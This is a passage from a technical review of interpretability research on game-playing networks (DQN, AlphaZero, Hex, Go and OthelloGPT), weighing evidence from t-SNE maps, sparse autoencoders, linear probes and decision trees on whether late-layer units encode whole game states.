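A DQN agent's last hidden layer receives information from the entire screen, so it could contain whole-state units. Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) mapped this layer for Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman in *Graying the black box*. They had a trained agent play each game, recorded the layer's activations for 120,000 states, and plotted each state's activations as a point using t-SNE, a method that keeps similar items close together. Colouring the points by facts about the game, such as the number of bricks left, showed what neighbouring states had in common.

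The groups on the maps correspond largely to stages of play. In Breakout, a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces above the bricks. States before and after the agent finishes its tunnel form separate groups, which divide further by the ball's position and direction. In Seaquest, the main division is between high and low oxygen, and states where the agent has picked up a diver lie apart from the rest. In Pacman, states group by how many bricks are left to eat.

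In one group of Breakout states, the ball slips through an unfinished tunnel because of an emulator bug. The agent gives these states the same high value as states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the layer represents how the game will develop as well as how the screen looks.

These maps are evidence against a layer made up entirely of whole-state units. In such a layer, any two states with their own units would activate completely different neurons. If all the units fired equally strongly, these states would all be equally far apart, and states without units would all produce activations of zero, so the map would not separate high oxygen from low oxygen. But one or two whole-state units among hundreds of ordinary ones would hardly change the map, because they would be inactive on nearly all 120,000 states.

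Some groups of states are also fairly narrow. Zahavy and colleagues note that the states in one Pacman group share a specific pattern of bricks and a player location. The neurons that produce such a group might respond to only a small part of the game, though that part would still include many frames.

The layer also represents details that are irrelevant to play. In Seaquest, states with three-digit scores lie in a different region of the map from states with four-digit scores, and in all three games the pixels of the score affect the value estimate. This sensitivity looks more like an unhelpful general feature than a stored state, because thousands of screens share the same number of score digits, although a whole-state unit would also have to be sensitive to such details. It may also harm the agent's play. Breakout's first screen is worth 448 points and the second differs only in the score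 display, yet agents at the time stopped at around 450 points.

### Features in Ms. Pac-Man agents

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for more specific features than a map can show. For *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) trained 24 DQNs on Ms. Pac-Man for 20,000 games each, then used another 20,000 games to train one autoencoder per network on a dense layer of 512 neurons. Each autoencoder had 2,048 features, but kept only the 50 strongest on each frame and set the rest to zero.

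Between 70% and 85% of the features were dead, meaning they never fired in a test of 2,500 games. In 17 of the 24 autoencoders, there were fewer live features than the layer's 512 neurons. The layer may not need many features, much as Norton's Pong agents with frozen filters needed only a few active neurons. Networks with moderate numbers of live features tended to play best, but this explained only a third of the variation in their scores.

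The number of dead features also determines how often the others fire on average. With 50 of 2,048 features active on each frame, the average activation frequency is 50/2,048, or 2.4%. If 80% of the features are dead, all 50 must come from the remaining 410, which fire on 12% of frames on average. The method therefore allows few live features that hardly ever fire, whatever the network contains.

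DuPlessie describes four features in detail. Two come from the 24 networks, and two come from *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, an earlier study of a single network.

| Feature | Study | Share of frames | When it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 748 | 24 networks | 7.97% | The player leaves the bottom-right corner after taking a power-up |
| 1410 | Single network | 2.39% | The player loses the last life |
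| 55 | Single network | 1.05% | The player moves left along the bottom |
| 63 | 24 networks | 0.56% | The player heads for the top-right power-up, or, less often, is in a position to eat a ghost |

Feature 55 is rare, but it is not a stored state. It makes the agent more likely to keep going left or turn upwards, and less likely to turn back. This effect applies wherever the ghosts are and however many pellets remain. The feature fires on 1.05% of frames, so it would fire about 10,500 times in a million frames.

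Feature 1410 fires when the player loses the last life, wherever the player is. DuPlessie is surprised that the network learned this, because no action can make a difference at that point. But a DQN also has to estimate value, and the player can't score any more points after losing the last life. Recognising this moment lets the network lower its estimate to zero, which reduces its training loss even though it doesn't improve play.

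Feature 63 fires in two distinct situations and seems to mix two concepts, which is odd because the autoencoder has well over a thousand dead features. Like the lookup-table features that Poupart found in Leela Chess Zero, feature 63 is a reminder that an autoencoder's features don't necessarily match the units or features of the network it describes.

### How rare features escape notice

DuPlessie considers features that fire on less than about 0.1% of frames unlikely to be interpretable. This rule comes from work on language models, where many autoencoder features cluster at extremely low activation frequencies, and features with moderate frequencies are more likely to make sense. The rule also has a practical basis, because a researcher cannot tell what a feature's frames have in common from only three examples, and such a rare feature may just be a by-product of the autoencoder's training.

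This cut-off removes whole-state features, which are what the search is meant to find. If each of DuPlessie's 2,500 test games lasts 400 decisions, there are a million frames and the cut-off is 1,000 frames. A feature that fires on a single frame falls short of it by a factor of 1,000. The opening screen is an exception because it appears in all 2,500 games, so a feature for that screen alone would have a frequency of 0.25% and count as an ordinary feature.

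DuPlessie acknowledges that a few of the features he counts as dead may fire on extremely rare inputs, but argues that these would be too rare to interpret anyway. That is true if interpreting a feature means finding what many examples share. But a feature that fired for only one exact screen would also have a clear interpretation, which a researcher could confirm by making small edits to that screen. Poupart used the same cut-off for chess, which could exclude such features there too.

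An autoencoder is also unlikely to learn a whole-state feature. It is trained to reconstruct all frames accurately, and 20,000 games at 400 decisions each supply eight million frames, so getting one slightly wrong adds almost nothing to the total error. It would be safer to examine the network's own neurons and list every one that fires only a handful of times, along with the frames and games in which it did. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that earlier work on robot policies used activation statistics to classify features as general or memorised.

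### Memorised trajectories in deterministic games

Storing single states would be most useful in a game that always plays out the same way. Ms. Pac-Man comes close, because the ghosts' movements depend only on the player's past inputs, so the same sequence of actions always produces the same game. When DuPlessie removed all randomness from the agent's actions in the single-network study, the agent scored exactly 2,130 points. An agent in such a game could memorize a good sequence of actions and use the screen only to keep track of its place.

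Deterministic play also makes recordings far less informative. If every game goes through the same 1,000 screens, a neuron that detects an approaching ghost may fire on only one of them and so look like a whole-state unit. Recording 2,500 such games provides no more evidence than recording one. To prevent memorisation, DuPlessie made the game repeat the previous action with 25% probability at each decision. The chance of 20 decisions passing without a repeat is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so long stretches of play seldom recur exactly.

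Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, provide the most direct evidence that a DQN variant can overfit to paths seen in training. Their network, i-DQN, encodes each screen as a list of 256 numbers, *h*(*s*), and compares it with 20 learned "keys" for each action. Every key has a fixed value *vᵢ* between −25 and 25, and the closer a key is to the encoded screen, the more weight *wᵢ* it gets:

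$$
Q(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{20} w_i^a(s)\,v_i .
$$

If, for a given screen, a key worth 20 has a weight of 0.8 and a key worth 10 has a weight of 0.2, the estimated value of the action is 18. A second network, trained to reconstruct screens from their encodings, can turn each key into a picture. For Ms. Pac-Man, the pictures of high-value keys showed yellow blobs in many places. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that these were memorised positions of the player.

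They then edited the games to see whether the agent would adapt. In Ms. Pac-Man, they placed an extra pellet right next to a path that the agent had followed in training. The agent ignored it and repeated its old moves. In Space Invaders, the agent had learned to clear a triangle of enemy ships by shooting from the far left. When they turned the triangle upside down, the agent tried the same approach and failed to clear the ships.

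These are only a few hand-made examples, and a more systematic test gave weaker support. Annasamy and Sycara chose actions by comparing the current screen with the pictures of the keys, and measured how often these actions matched the agent's real choices. They expected 80–90% agreement if the network was memorising arrangements of objects. The best result in Ms. Pac-Man was about 31%, compared with 11% for random choice among nine actions. They suggest that poor reconstructions may explain the gap, but the result could equally mean that the network was not memorising.

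Even if the agent memorised its paths, the pellet test counts against whole-state encoding. A whole-state unit would stop firing when an extra pellet appeared, and an agent that relied on such units would lose its place on the path. The agent behaved as if nothing had changed, and Annasamy and Sycara think its encoding probably did not represent the pellet. It seems to have followed its route using a few coarse cues, such as the player's position. Many slightly different screens share these cues, so an agent can memorise a trajectory without storing any complete state.

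A CoinRun network trained on only 100 levels behaved similarly. It completed nearly all of those levels but only about 63% of new ones. Its value estimate rose smoothly during a level, as if it had memorised how much time was left, and many of its features responded to irrelevant background objects. Two researchers judged an average of 20% of the features interpretable, compared with 84% for networks trained on 100,000 levels, though they weren't fully blind to which network was which. A unit that detects one background object might fire in only one place in one level. It would be easy to mistake for a whole-state unit in a recording, but it would keep firing if everything else on the screen changed.

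### Distributed representations in Generals.io

Training on random levels doesn't guarantee that a network's features will be easy to find. Generals.io is a strategy game in which two players, hidden from each other by fog, expand their armies across a grid and try to capture the opposing general. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a transformer that ranked first on the public ladder for ten consecutive weeks and beat the two strongest human players. Like the Capture the Flag agents, it trained on randomly generated maps and couldn't see much of the game.

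Straka and colleagues looked for game concepts in the attention heads of a video-game transformer, the parts that determine how much each token draws on the others. They described the representations as "largely distributed" and found that most heads had no clean interpretation. Many heads also appeared to change function when the game entered a new phase, such as the first contact with the enemy. A unit like this could look highly selective in a sample of openings but not in a sample of endgames.

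One of the 56 heads stood out because it directs the attention of the token used for the value estimate towards where the opponent's general is likely to be. Straka and colleagues compared the head's attention peak with the general's true location over 2,048 games, on a map divided into 64 patches.

| Phase of the game | Peak on the right patch | Peak at most one patch away |
|---|---|---|
| Before contact with the enemy | 3% | 23% |
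| After contact, general still hidden | 32% | 79% |
| General revealed | 94% | 99% |
| Random guessing | 1.6% | 12% |

The 94% is unsurprising because the network's input includes the general's location once the player has seen it. The 32% is more impressive because the network must infer the location from indirect evidence. The likely position of a hidden general is a high-level feature that applies in every game, so this head is very different from a detector for a single state. Straka and colleagues did not establish whether the head affects the agent's moves.

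The contrast with Capture the Flag is limited because the two studies examined different parts of their networks. Jaderberg and colleagues searched all the neurons of a recurrent state for the best match to a known fact, while Straka and colleagues looked at where attention heads attend. The Generals.io network could still contain a neuron for a fact such as "the enemy has been sighted", or even a unit that responds to a whole game state, which an analysis of its attention heads would not reveal.

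## Which concepts can be read from early and late layers

A layer can represent a high-level feature even if no single unit does. Suppose one unit's activation is the number of threats against the enemy king plus the number of pawns, and another's is the number of pawns alone. A high value of the first unit could mean many threats or many pawns, but subtracting the second activation from the first gives the number of threats. A probe can be trained to find such combinations across a layer. Training one probe per layer shows how deep in the network a concept becomes easy to read out.

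### How researchers score a probe

McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for every concept and every layer, at many stages of AlphaZero's training. If *cₙ* is the concept's value in position *n* and **z***ₙ* is the list of the layer's activations, training finds the weights **w** and the constant *b* that minimise

$$
\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf z_n+b-c_n\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf w\rVert_1+\lambda|b| .
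$$

The first term is the average squared error over *N* training positions. The other terms are a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. For yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the player is in check, the probe also converts its output into a probability.

For numerical concepts, the score on unseen positions is

$$
r^2=1-\frac{\sum_m (c_m-\hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m-\bar c)^2},
$$

where *ĉ* is the probe's prediction and *c̄* is the concept's average value. If the true values are 1, 2 and 6 and the probe predicts 2, 2 and 5, the squared errors add up to 2. The squared distances from the average of 3 add up to 14, so *r*² is 1 − 2/14, or 0.86. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0. Yes-or-no concepts have equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and their score is twice the accuracy minus 1. Coin-tossing therefore scores 0, and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

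McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 games in ChessBase, a database of human games, and removed duplicates. For each numerical concept, they drew 100,000 training positions and 30,000 test positions. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation function and programmed another 116 themselves.

As controls, McGrath and colleagues probed the raw input and the layers of an untrained network, and also trained probes to predict random numbers. Only a score above those for the input and the untrained network shows that training has made a concept easier to read. The random-number probes necessarily scored zero at every layer, because nothing about a new position can predict a random number attached to it. This control can reveal errors in the procedure but not what a layer represents.

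### AlphaZero's chess network

Many concepts are hard to read from any layer during roughly the first 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, scores rise quickly with depth and typically level off around layer 10 of 20. From 64,000 steps onwards, for example, probes predict Stockfish's total evaluation with an *r*² above 0.75 after ten layers. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers choose moves or compute features outside their list of concepts. The probes are therefore least informative about the second half of the network, where whole-state units are supposed to be.

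Probes for checks and for possible queen captures improve over the first few layers. This fits the network's 3×3 filters, which need several layers to compute long moves. The probe score for mate threats, where the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn, keeps rising throughout the network, so the later layers evidently still process threats.

In a well-trained network, the *r*² for Stockfish's threats score peaks at an early layer and then drops sharply. This score adds up dangers such as undefended pieces and pawns that could safely advance to attack something more valuable. The same happens with Stockfish's imbalance score, which compares combinations of pieces and, for instance, rates a pair of bishops above a bishop and a knight. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers may use this information and then discard it, or may encode it in a form that a linear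 probe cannot read.

Material can appear to be an early or a late concept, depending on how it is defined. A probe can read the number of pieces each side has from any layer, including the input. The difference between the two sides becomes readable only after training, and is easier to read from deeper layers. Stockfish's material score, which also includes terms for the particular position, becomes less readable from the later layers after 100,000 training steps. The bishop pair is clearest in middle to late layers near the end of training, according to the summary in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*.

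King safety depends on which pieces attack the squares around the king and how well its pawns shelter it. McGrath and colleagues plot it by layer in an appendix, but they mainly discuss its relation to the value estimate *v*. They fitted

$$
\hat v=\tanh(\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf c+b),
$$

where **c** holds six Stockfish scores: material, king safety, threats, mobility, space and imbalance. Material began to predict the value estimate at 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed at 32,000 or later.

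Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, reached a similar conclusion before seeing these results. He looked through 100 games between the networks from 32,000 and 64,000 training steps and judged that they differed mainly in their understanding of king safety. These findings indicate when in training the concept came to influence play, but not which layer encodes it.

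### Hex: the same pattern at two depths

In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a board of hexagonal cells. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* describes probes of AlphaZero-style networks that play Hex on a 9×9 board. The main network has eight layers of 512 neurons and no convolutions, so every neuron in its first layer can depend on the whole board.

The nine concepts are patterns that Hex players learn by name. In a bridge, for example, two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other, and the pieces connect. For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards. To make boards with the concept, they placed the pattern somewhere and added random enemy pieces. They made the other boards by scattering the pattern's pieces.

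They also built two versions of each concept. In the long-term version, the pattern stands alone and is useful but not enough to win. In the short-term version, chains link the pattern to the player's edges, so using it wins the game.

As a control, the researchers scrambled the boards by moving each cell's contents to another cell, using the same rearrangement every time. A scrambled board contains the same information but makes no sense as a Hex position. They then subtracted the probe's accuracy on scrambled boards from its accuracy on real ones. Two ladder patterns scored poorly on this measure because they were easy to detect even on scrambled boards. The researchers suggest that these patterns have few possible configurations because they occur along the edges. A probe could nearly memorise so few configurations.

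Short-term concepts were easiest to read from the final layers, and long-term concepts from the middle layers. Smaller networks with two and four layers showed the same pattern. The researchers propose two explanations, and both could be right. Short-term concepts may need more information from across the board and therefore more depth, or they may be close to the output because they directly determine the next move. Unlike AlphaZero's chess network, a fully connected network doesn't need the extra depth to bring distant cells together, but it could still need it to check that the chains reach the edges.

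### Go commentary and small chessboards

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their concepts from the words of human commentators. They collected 9,524 full-size Go games with move-by-move comments and trained probes to predict from a position whether its comment contained a given word. The words were the 30 most common Go terms, plus 60 ordinary words as controls. For comparison, they wrote rules that detect four patterns directly on the board, such as a wall of four stones in a row.

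The probes read two networks that choose moves, one trained to imitate human players and one trained by self-play. Each score is the probability that a probe ranks a random position with the word or pattern above a random position without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rule-defined patterns averaged 0.96 and 0.98 in the two networks and were easiest to read from early layers. The Go terms averaged 0.68 and 0.70 and were easiest to read from later layers.

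Tomlin and colleagues conclude that later layers encode abstractions similar to those in human commentary. But a comment also reflects what the commentator thought worth mentioning. Tomlin and colleagues point out that annotators often don't mention an "atari" because everyone can see it. Predicting the word therefore requires estimating how much an atari matters as well as detecting it.

The probes could also rely on correlated facts. The probe for "fuseki", the term for the opening, scored about 0.85, but it could predict the word fairly well just from how few stones are on the board. The control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, well above "atari" at 0.69 and 0.73.

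Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, applied the AlphaZero method to convolutional networks for chess on 4×5 and 6×6 boards. They probed for material advantage, mate threats, threats to the opponent's queen, and check. In the 6×6 network, queen threats were readable mainly from the first layers and check mainly from the last. In the 4×5 network, check remained hard to read throughout training, even though the agent drew almost all its games, which is the correct result on that board. Evidently, a network can play well without representing an important concept in a form that a linear probe can read.

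### Is deeper more abstract?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a large 18-layer chess transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away). Accuracy reached about 80–85% in the early layers and fell to 50–65% by layer 15.

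| Network | Easiest to read from early or middle layers | Easiest to read from late layers |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish's threats and imbalance scores | Mate threats |
| Hex | Patterns that help only in the long term | The same patterns when they win at once |
| Go | Patterns defined by simple rules | Terms from human commentary |
| 6×6 chess | Threats to the opponent's queen | Being in check |
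| Chess transformer | All six strategic concepts | None of the six |

Only the Go results clearly fit the idea that deeper layers are more abstract. Being in check is a simple fact that follows from the rules, but it appears in late layers on the 6×6 board. Stockfish's threats score is a summary judgement about the whole position, yet it peaks in AlphaZero's early layers. In Hex, a bridge is equally abstract in both versions but appears in different layers.

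Most of the table fits better with the idea that late layers represent whatever directly affects the next move. A player in check has few legal moves, and a player facing a mate threat must respond to it. Even the Go terms fit, since the comments discuss particular moves. But this explanation was proposed after the results were known, and these studies used different networks, concepts and scores.

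Probing results show that features do not steadily become more complex with depth. Late layers drop some complex concepts and keep some simple ones, so a unit's depth alone is a poor reason to expect it to encode something as complex as a whole game state.

### Whether the network computes and uses the concept

A probe is itself a small trained model, so it may compute a concept that the network doesn't. In Hammersborg and Strümke's 6×6 network, probes detected material advantages and mate threats before the network had any training. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's size and its residual connections, which carry information about the board through all layers. The probes then computed the concepts from that information. Keeping probes linear and penalising their weights limits how much they can compute but doesn't eliminate the problem.

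Simple probes can also miss information that is present in the network. McGrath and colleagues describe a hypothetical channel that marks the square of a queen that can be captured. A linear probe needs a weight for each of the 64 squares to read this channel completely. The penalty on the probe's weights may leave weights only on the squares where queens are captured most often, so the probe would miss captures on other squares.

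Pálsson and Björnsson examined this problem in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024) using an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. It compressed chess positions from 768 numbers to 32 and reconstructed them almost perfectly, so the 32 numbers must have contained whether White had a queen. Yet a linear probe's accuracy on them fell during training, while a small neural network probe followed the true trend more closely. The drop in AlphaZero's later layers could likewise reflect a change in how the information is encoded rather than a loss of information.

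Even if a concept is present, the network may not use it. Pálsson and Björnsson tested this for six concepts in Stockfish's evaluation network. For each concept, they retrained the network without any positions where the concept held. Each retrained version then played 9,000 games against the regular one, and they used its loss in Elo to measure the concept's importance. Removing positions where only one side had a queen lowered the rating by 31.6 points. The loss was 21.7 points for positions where only one side had a pair of bishops, and 10.0 for a pair of knights. Removing positions with exactly five pawns on dark squares, a concept chosen to be irrelevant, made no significant difference.

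Probe accuracy was nearly the same for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although the bishop pair mattered about twice as much. Across all six concepts, accuracy and importance had a correlation of about 0.7, which is not statistically significant with only six data points. The drop in probe accuracy when the network had never seen the concept in training was a better guide to importance, with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.92. Measuring this drop requires retraining the network for every concept, which would take a great deal of computation for AlphaZero. Stockfish's network is also shallow, and Pálsson and Björnsson probed only its second layer, so their results don't show how reliable probes are at different depths.

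The Hex researchers tested whether the agent used the concepts in play. They set up boards where it could win only by using a given pattern, and by the end of training it could do so with all the patterns that help a player connect. It did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them, and still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests. But the researchers didn't check whether the network makes mistakes on the same boards as the probe. For Leela Chess Zero, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes a measure that doesn't use probes. It calculates how the moves each layer favours would change Stockfish's concept scores.

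Changing one concept at a time would be more conclusive, but the rules of chess often prevent this. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned against its own king. Moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, so one concept can't change without the other.

### Why accuracy on new positions counts against whole-state layers

When testing for whole-state units, whether the probe works on new positions matters more than whether the network uses the concept. If a layer consisted entirely of whole-state units, each responding to only one position in the probe's training set, a probe without a penalty could set each unit's weight to produce the right answer for its position. It could do this for any concept, even random numbers. With 16,384 units and 100,000 training positions, the probe would fit about 16% of the positions exactly and predict a constant for the rest,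 so its *r*² on the training positions would be about 0.16. With a unit for every position, its *r*² would be 1.

None of these units would activate on new positions, so the probe would predict the same value every time and its *r*² would be about zero. But the probe for Stockfish's total evaluation scores above 0.75 at AlphaZero's layer 10, so that layer cannot consist only of whole-state units. It must contain features that many positions share.

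The probe's errors support this conclusion. McGrath and colleagues examined the test positions where the layer 10 probe's evaluation differed most from Stockfish's. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. If the layer stored separate positions, there would be no reason for these errors to share this feature.

AlphaZero also learned from its own games, while the test positions came from human games, so the network had probably never seen most of them apart from common openings. The Hex boards were artificial, so the Hex network is even less likely to have stored them during training.

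The argument depends on the training and test sets sharing no positions, because a unit that encodes a whole state can help the probe on a test position that also appeared in training. McGrath and colleagues removed duplicates. Hammersborg and Strümke don't describe doing so, and their positions came from self-play on tiny boards, where repeats are likely, so their scores are weaker evidence.

Positions from the same game pose a similar problem, because a unit that fires for one position and its near neighbours would also score well. If ChessBase games average 80 positions, McGrath and colleagues' training set contains about 1.25% of the available positions. Only about 5% of test positions would then have a training position within two half-moves in the same game, too few to explain the high scores. Neighbours could matter much more in the Go study, which has about 48 comments per game. Unless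 its test sets consist of whole games, most test positions have near neighbours in the training set.

In a harder test, Lomasov and colleagues applied probes trained on standard chess to 240 positions from Chess960, which shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start. With the best of their three methods, accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the concept. For knight outposts, it fell from 83.6% to 72.4%.

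They interpret the drop as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. But probes trained on Chess960 itself reached only 72.5% for outposts, so the positions may be harder to classify, or 240 of them may be too few to train on. In either case, the probes would have scored only about 50% if the layer just stored positions.

The same argument applies to AlphaZero's last layer, where many of the chosen concepts are hard to read. The value head computes its estimate from that layer's activations, much as a probe would. If the layer contained only whole-state units, the head would give almost every new position the same estimate, and the network would be useless on positions it had not stored.

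A few whole-state units among thousands of others would not affect any of these scores, and McGrath and colleagues' probes would always give them zero weight. For example, a unit might fire in only one of the 50,000 or more training positions for a yes-or-no concept, at the maximum activation of 15. Giving it a weight of *w* would lower the average error by less than 0.0001*w* but add at least 0.01*w* to the penalty, so the best weight is exactly zero.

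## Whether late units follow short rules

Researchers use a probe to look for a chosen concept across a whole layer. They can also fit a decision tree to a single unit to find facts about the board that predict when it fires, which makes trees better suited to judging whether a particular unit encodes a whole game state.

### Fitting a decision tree to one unit

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is e3 empty?". Each path ends in a leaf, which predicts the unit's average activation over the positions that reach it. The tree's depth is the largest number of questions on any path. If a short tree predicts a unit's activation well, the unit encodes a feature we can describe in a few words.

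In tic-tac-toe, the detector for a completed top row needs only three questions, while a whole-state unit needs nine, one for each square. Any wrong square ends the questions, so the whole-state unit's tree has only ten leaves, and the unit fires at one of them. The template that tolerates two wrong squares also needs up to nine questions, but its tree must track the number of mismatches, so it has 120 leaves, and the unit fires at 36 of them. A tree that needs nearly every square therefore suggests something close to a whole-state unit, and the number of firing leaves shows how close.

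A short decision tree can fit a sample perfectly even if the unit encodes whole game states. Ten questions that each halve the remaining positions can single out one position among 1,000. But the tree would also predict activations on new positions where the unit stays inactive.

A poor fit is also ambiguous, because the unit may follow a short rule that uses facts the researcher didn't give the tree. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for features that detect stable discs in Othello, which the opponent can't flip for the rest of the game. By their simplified definition, an edge disc is stable if an unbroken row of discs connects it to a corner. A tree given only the contents of single squares may have to check all eight squares of the edge to decide whether a disc on d1 is stable, but it needs only one check if "d1 is stable" is among the facts it is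 given.

### Rule-like neurons in OthelloGPT

Du and colleagues studied a version of OthelloGPT, a transformer that predicts the next move in Othello from the list of moves so far, without being given the board. A legal move in Othello must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The training games consist of random legal moves, so the model learns which moves are legal but not which are good.

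*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) proposed that the model computes the board state using many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules. The model has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. The researchers fitted a decision tree to each of the 2,048 neurons in the dense part of a layer. The trees could use 320 facts: whether each square is empty, the player's or the opponent's (192 facts), which square the last move used (64), and which discs it flipped (64). They limited each tree to four questions and fitted the trees on 6,000 games.

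In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Neurons with good fits were concentrated in layers 5 and 6, and many of them detect that a particular move is legal along a particular line. A typical rule would be that C0 is empty, D1 holds an enemy disc and E2 holds one of the player's own. This rule depends on only three of the 64 squares, so the neuron detects a local feature, even though it is late in the network and has access to every earlier move.

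The rules also describe what the neurons do in the model. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when Singh and colleagues replaced well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead. They also switched off only the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the central squares, this cut the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the move legal. The effect is specific to the pattern but incomplete, so the model must have other ways of recognising most legal moves.

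*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) reports mild evidence against the idea that single neurons carry out interpretable rules, but it tested only one set of rules, and these were about which discs flip.

Some of the other 1,135 neurons in layer 5 could need more than four questions, since a move that traps three enemy discs already involves five squares. A low score therefore doesn't show that a neuron is a whole-state unit. The study could hardly have recognised such a unit, because each leaf had to contain at least 50 training positions. If a neuron fires with strength *r* on only one sampled position, the leaf containing that position predicts at most *r*/50, and the tree explains about 2% of the variance. Positions from the first few moves are exceptions because they recur in many games.

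### The 6×6 study

Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reached an apparently opposite result with a six-layer model of Othello on a 6×6 board, also trained on random games. Zhang fitted trees to learned features instead of neurons, using one set of features from transcoders for the dense part of each layer and another from sparse autoencoders for the layer's output.

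The trees predicted only whether a feature was active. Their score was F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted activations that are correct) with recall (the share of actual activations that the tree finds):

$$
F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} .
$$

The share of transcoder features with an F1 above 0.99 fell from 58.1% in layer 0 to 1.8% in layer 5, the last layer. Zhang concludes that early layers encode simple facts and late layers encode complex, distributed ones. However, shares calculated from Zhang's counts show that the fall depends heavily on the F1 cut-off.

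| Layer | Transcoder, F1 > 0.99 | Transcoder, F1 > 0.90 | Autoencoder, F1 > 0.99 | Autoencoder, F1 > 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

With a cut-off of 0.90, the last layer's transcoder features are easier to describe than those of layers 2 to 4. The last layer's autoencoder also has more features above 0.99 than the first layer's (280 against 221). These features make up a smaller share of the last layer only because the analysis includes nearly seven times as many features from that layer.

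An F1 of 0.90 is a weak standard here, though, because Zhang sampled equal numbers of positions where a feature was active and inactive. Suppose a tree correctly predicts 90% of a feature's activations and wrongly predicts activation on 10% of the other positions. Its F1 is 0.90 on a balanced sample, but if the feature is active on 1% of ordinary positions, false positives outnumber true positives by eleven to one and the F1 drops to 0.15. Most of the last layer's trees with an F1 above 0.90 are also deep, and Zhang doesn't consider them understandable to a person.

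### Whether the two results conflict

| | Singh and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 8×8 | 6×6 |
| Layers | 0 to 7 | 0 to 5 |
| Units | The network's own neurons | Learned features |
| Facts offered | 320 | About 700 |
| Maximum depth | 4 questions | 10 questions |
| Standard | Over 70% of variance explained | F1 above 0.99 |

The two studies mostly don't conflict, because both found that the last layer is hard to describe. "Layer 5" is the last layer of Zhang's model but the sixth of eight in Singh and colleagues' model. Singh and colleagues left their last layer out of the replacement experiment because simple rules did not explain it well.

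The two studies also use different standards. A tree that explains 75% of a neuron's variance counts as a success in one, while a tree with an F1 of 0.98 falls short in the other. A layer of approximate rules would therefore look rule-like by the first standard but not the second.

The two studies' results are harder to reconcile for the early layers, where Zhang found the clearest rules and Singh and colleagues found few. Zhang attributes this to superposition, in which single neurons mix several features that the transcoder separates. The trees' inputs may also matter, because Zhang's trees could use the six most recent moves and the other study's only the last one. Having only the last move is a disadvantage in layers that are still computing the board from the move list. Fitting both kinds of tree to the neurons and learned features of one network would settle the question.

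Neither result suggests that late layers store whole states. Features that stored whole states would rarely be active. In Zhang's transcoders, an average of 13.6 of the 543 features in use in layer 0 (2.5%) are active at a time, compared with 227.9 of 3,151 (7.2%) in layer 5. The average late feature is therefore active on more positions than the average early one, as in Poupart's autoencoders for chess.

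Zhang also checked whether better classifiers could describe the features that the trees could not. For 13% of the transcoder features and 20% of the autoencoder features, neither a single tree nor a random forest of 100 trees exceeded an F1 of 0.90. Zhang attributes these failures to missing facts. The 700 facts include the contents of every square, so the missing facts must be useful summaries, such as stability, rather than information about the board.

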